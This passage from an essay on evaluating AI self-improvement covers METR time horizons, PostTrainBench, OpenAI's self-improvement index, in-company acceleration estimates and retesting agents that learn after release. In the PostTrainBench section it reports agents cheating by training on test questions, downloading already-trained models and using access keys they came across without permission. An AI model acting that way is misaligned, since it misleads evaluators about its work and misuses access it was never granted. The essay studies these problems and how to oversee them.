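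The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for models as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

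It is also unclear how well the time horizons describe ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's results with figures from inside two companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times the horizon on Google's. Part of the gap may come from Naam's method, which converts scores on a different index into time horizons, but a gap that large is hard to explain by conversion error alone.

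Time horizons are also a flawed test of learning because a longer horizon may come from more knowledge, better learning or both. A person who takes ten hours over a task may spend six of them learning something the model already knows, so the model can succeed without learning anything. Timing experts reduces this problem, but experts also look things up.

### PostTrainBench and its successors

An agent that improves a model seems closer to self-improvement than one that fixes a program. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tests agents on *post-training*, the stage in which developers turn a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. The agent gets a small model that has not been post-trained, a target benchmark, one powerful graphics processor, internet access and ten hours. It must find or create the training data, choose a method and submit a trained model. The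 test pairs each of four small models with each of seven benchmarks, on subjects including school arithmetic, programming and health advice, for a total of 28 combinations.

The overall score weights each benchmark in inverse proportion to the gap between the scores of the official, fully trained models and those of the starting models. Official training adds 27.5 points on AIME, a difficult mathematics test, and 83.5 on BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software tools correctly. So a point on AIME counts about three times as much as a point on BFCL.

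*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports much higher scores, from November, for newer agents:

| What produced the model | Overall score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 7.5 |
| No further training, but examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 |
| TrainExplorer, using GLM-5.2 | 39.0 |
| The official developers' training | 51.1 |

The normalised gain, with the official score as the maximum, was 0.36 for Opus 4.6 and 0.72 for TrainExplorer. This comparison makes the agents look slightly better than they are. The starting models often fail because they don't answer in the required format, and a few examples in the prompt raise their score by more than ten points without any training, so some of the agents' gain probably came from teaching the format. The official developers also trained their models for general use, whereas each agent trained its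 model for one benchmark. This helps explain why an agent's version of a small model scored 89% at calling tools, while Google's own version scored 67%.

Agents tend to settle on a method early, which *TrainExplorer* calls "strategy lock-in". They start by training on worked examples and then adjust the details, much as GPT-5 kept making its one potion. The TrainExplorer agent had a library of more than 300 papers and had to change one component at a time, so that it could tell which change had helped. It switched strategies 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code, another harness, using the same model. In tests on one of the small models, the score fell from 37.8 to 32.5 without the library-based planning and to 34.2 without the one-change rule. People designed both features, so the experiment shows that better regulation of research improves results, but not that the agent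 can regulate its own research.

Rank and colleagues also saw agents cheat in three ways. Some trained on the test questions, some downloaded a model that its developers had already trained, and some used access keys they had come across to generate training data without permission. PostTrainBench leaves the choice of sources to the agent, and an agent judged only by its final score has a reason to pick the source closest to the answers. A language model checks for the first two kinds of cheating, and a run that it flags gets the untrained model's score.

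PostTrainBench is an odd measure of self-improvement because the agent trains another model and doesn't change itself. Its role is like that of the pupils who taught Betty, a computer character. Researchers tested those pupils and found that they often learned something from teaching, but PostTrainBench tests only the model being trained.

### OpenAI's self-improvement index

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) combines several tests into an "RSI Index", for recursive self-improvement. Sol scored 57.9%, which was 16.2 points more than GPT-5.5. The announcement gives these results for the index and four of its tests:

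| Test | Sol | Terra, a cheaper model | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging OpenAI's research | 68.3% | 67.8% | 50.0% |
| Writing fast code for OpenAI's hardware | 61.1% | 49.2% | 29.3% |
| Speeding up a small training run (NanoGPT) | 9.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| A shorter PostTrainBench | 50.3% | 51.5% | 38.8% |
| RSI Index | 57.9% | 56.3% | 41.7% |

Sol's four scores average 47.3%, so the index isn't their plain average.

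The tests differ in how closely they resemble research. The debugging test uses 41 real faults that took OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. The NanoGPT score is the percentage of training time that the agent saves while still reaching a target. If the original script takes ten minutes, Sol's score of 9.7% means its version takes about nine, while the best human solution, at 72.4%, takes less than three. The shorter PostTrainBench allows five hours and measures normalised gain in each of 12 combinations, with the official model's score as the maximum.

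OpenAI cautions that NanoGPT covers a tiny model and doesn't show that an agent could plan and run the training of a leading one. It also reports that on the shorter PostTrainBench, agents often relied on a narrow set of strategies, and with more reasoning effort they sometimes focused so closely on the evaluation that their results got worse. OpenAI replaced two of its older tests, one because models were approaching the maximum score and the other because some of its problems turned out to be impossible. An index whose tests change can't give a continuous record of progress unless someone runs old models on the new tests, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5.

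### Estimates from inside the companies

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures how much AI has changed research at a company. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range for this estimate as about 1.3 to 3. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusion.

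METR's factor of about two is well below OpenAI's fivefold threshold and close to Anthropic's threshold of two years' progress in one. But Anthropic's 2025 policy measured progress in effective training compute and compared it with progress from 2018 to 2024. METR's factor is based on benchmark scores and uses a later baseline period, when progress was already faster, so it is not enough to determine whether Anthropic has reached its threshold.

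An experiment can isolate a model's effect better than a company's history can. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each person to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The people with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, which is a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is good evidence about one task, but because METR chose the task, the pilot can't show whether either model would have proposed it.

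OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company has built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports figures from November that show uneven performance. The agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs, and failed at 75% of the harder programming tasks.

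### Who makes the five decisions

These evaluations can be compared using the five decisions in a stretch of study, if "what to learn" also covers what to fix or improve:

| Evaluation | What to learn | From what | How | When to stop | Whether it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | People | Mostly people | Agent | Agent, within a limit | People |
| OpenAI's debugging test | People | People | Agent | Agent | People |
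| NanoGPT | People | People | Agent | Agent, within a limit | People |
| PostTrainBench | People | Agent | Agent | Agent, within ten hours | People |
| TrainExplorer on PostTrainBench | People | Agent, with a library people compiled | Agent, within a fixed loop | Fixed budget | People |

People set the goal and the final test in every row, as they do in EdgeBench. Agents check their own work along the way. In PostTrainBench, they test their partly trained models on the target benchmark and change their approach when the scores are poor. But the agents didn't choose the benchmark, and success means scoring higher on it. *TrainExplorer* makes this explicit by defining the problem as finding the training procedure that scores highest under a fixed evaluator.

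By the count used for help levels, the first three rows are at level 3 and PostTrainBench is at level 2. But PostTrainBench differs from level 2 on the ladder, because its agents choose their sources and don't decide what counts as success. It is one of the few tests in which agents choose their own sources in a real technical subject, although it scores only the result of that choice.

A few tasks give the agent somewhat more freedom. OpenAI's debugging test includes six extra tasks in which a model has to rediscover misbehaviour, or a faulty training environment, that researchers found in real experiments. Nobody tells the model what to look for, so these tasks test whether it notices a problem, though researchers still chose the experiments and knew the answers. METR's request for new evaluations comes closer to asking the agent to set its own goal, since deciding what is worth measuring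 is a large part of designing a test. METR's staff then judged the designs, which seems unavoidable without an answer key.

The most interesting possible exception is an internal OpenAI project. The Decoder reports that Sol post-trained Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, from what OpenAI called a "fairly underspecified prompt". An OpenAI researcher said a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work. Sol's freedom was still limited, because people had decided that Luna needed training, and the instructions in OpenAI's illustration cover the training settings, the choice of processors, and how to launch and verify the run. Sol may have made many decisions within those limits, but a loose prompt isn't evidence that it did if other instructions fill in the gaps.

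### What measures of learning would add

Research on self-regulated learning suggests three additions to these tests. Evaluators could use the logs to classify how agents choose goals and use sources, ask agents for predictions before they see results, and test the agents again later. PostTrainBench is a convenient benchmark for trying all three.

Rank and colleagues print part of a log that shows an agent changing its approach after a failed training run, which the final score does not record. Claude Opus 4.5 was training a small model to write programs, in a test that allowed ten hours altogether. Its first training run timed out after nearly six hours, when the progress display showed that the run was only 38% complete and needed another nine hours. The agent then cut its training data from about 203,000 examples to 20,000 and finished with a score of 37.3%, up from zero.

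Someone coding the agent's behavior would credit Opus with changing its plan in response to evidence, but would also want to know why the change took six hours. The agent may have failed to monitor the run, or the harness may have kept it from seeing the display until the command ended. These problems need different fixes, and a second run in which the agent can check the display at any time would help distinguish them. Recording where each batch of training data came from would also catch some forms of cheating that a check of the finished model would miss.

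For the second addition, the harness could ask a copy of the agent, before each training run, what score it expects. Evaluators could then apply the usual measures of confidence. Asking for two predictions would be more informative, one for the target benchmark and one for a related test that the agent hasn't seen. If the agent expects both scores to rise and only the first does, it has taught the small model something narrower than it realised. An agent that correctly predicts that only the first will rise understands the limits of its work, even if its score is no better.

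The third addition would test whether the agent itself has learned anything. After the agent has trained one small model, evaluators could start a fresh session with its notes and ask it to train a different small model for the same benchmark. Another copy would do the same without the notes. If the copy with the notes does better, the agent has learned something about training that outlasts the session. Doing this for all seven benchmarks takes 21 runs, seven to write the notes and 14 to compare the copies. At Rank and colleagues' figure of up to $30 per run for the processor, that costs at most $630, plus the fees for the agent's model. The test would need several repeats, because scores on some of the benchmarks vary widely from run to run.

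None of these additions would test whether the agent can choose a goal. To test that, evaluators would have to stop telling the agent which benchmark to improve. They could give it a small model and a month of users' questions with the model's answers, and say only that the model should become more useful to those people. The agent would have to find out what the model was bad at, such as unit conversions, then find data and train it. Evaluators would then test the model on new questions from the same people and, with suitable comparison copies, could also calculate a choice score. This task is close to what a research team at an AI company does, and much closer to the companies' higher thresholds than improving one known score is.

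### Whether it matters who chose the goal

One can object that all this measures the wrong thing. An agent that learns how to break into a power company's network is equally dangerous whether it chose the subject or a user assigned it, and users can supply any goal the agent wouldn't think of. On this view, safety evaluators should test for dangerous abilities directly and leave self-direction to psychologists. The companies' thresholds fit this view, since a doubling in the speed of AI research matters whoever planned the research. Measuring learning would also take money that evaluators could spend on testing more abilities.

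Much of this objection is right. For deliberate misuse, it hardly matters which subjects an agent prefers to learn. The objection also suggests a test that takes fewer resources, which evaluators should run first. They can choose a dangerous ability, tell the agent to acquire it in a sealed environment, and see how far it gets in a week. This is help level 1, in which evaluators supply the goal. An agent that can't learn the ability when told to is unlikely to learn it by accident.

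But the objection holds only if evaluators know which abilities to test. They choose them based on what people already consider dangerous and what the model can do before release. An agent that picks its own subjects may acquire a combination of abilities that they didn't think to test. For example, an agent that handles a company's invoices might study the payment system to deal with errors, and then the staff's approval habits to get invoices through faster. Neither subject looks alarming alone, but together they are most of what someone would need to commit fraud. A filter on users' requests wouldn't catch this, because no user asked the agent to study either subject.

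The example is invented, and there is little evidence on how often agents in use acquire abilities that their evaluators would have wanted to test. Most current agents study only what their task requires, so the case for measuring goal choice is weaker than the case for measuring how much an agent can learn when told to. The two measures work best together, because the level 1 test shows how much an agent could learn and evaluators can use records of the goals it chooses to decide which abilities to test. Recording goals takes little extra work once the harness keeps a full log.

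Another reason to include both is that METR's evidence suggests models lag in judgement, and choosing a goal without a checkable answer is mostly judgement. If this lag is what still keeps people in charge of AI research, evaluations that always supply the goal will show steady progress but won't detect when the agent takes over the last human decision, which is choosing the goal.

### What should follow a positive result

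If an agent passes at help level 0, the results of testing it with an empty store of notes will eventually go out of date, so the developer should decide before release what will trigger a new test. A pass doesn't show that the agent is dangerous.

The trigger for retesting should depend on how much the agent has learned as well as on the calendar. An agent that has added two notes in three months hardly needs retesting, while one that has written 400 programs in a week does. Other reasonable triggers are a goal in a subject the original tests didn't cover, permission to edit the harness, and any training of the model itself. The retest should use a copy of the agent with everything it has saved. It should repeat the tests of dangerous abilities and of whether the agent refuses harmful requests, then add a test of whatever the agent has chosen to study.

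This is harder for a widely used agent, because thousands of copies may each learn different things. If 2% of them have acquired an ability that matters, a developer who retests 50 copies at random has a 64% chance of including at least one that has it, and a 95% chance with 150 copies. Choosing copies by what they have studied would work better, since the logs show which ones have studied something unusual. If copies can share skills, the developer should also test the shared collection, because one copy's discovery can quickly reach all the others.

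The developer also needs a way to act on the retest results. If the developer keeps dated versions of each store, it can remove a skill and return the agent to an earlier state. This works for notes and programs, but it is much less reliable after training has changed the model's weights, because nobody can simply delete one ability from them. If an agent can retrain its own model, the developer should therefore run a full evaluation before the new model replaces the old one. Until the retest is finished, the developer can freeze the store and let the agent keep working with what it already knows.
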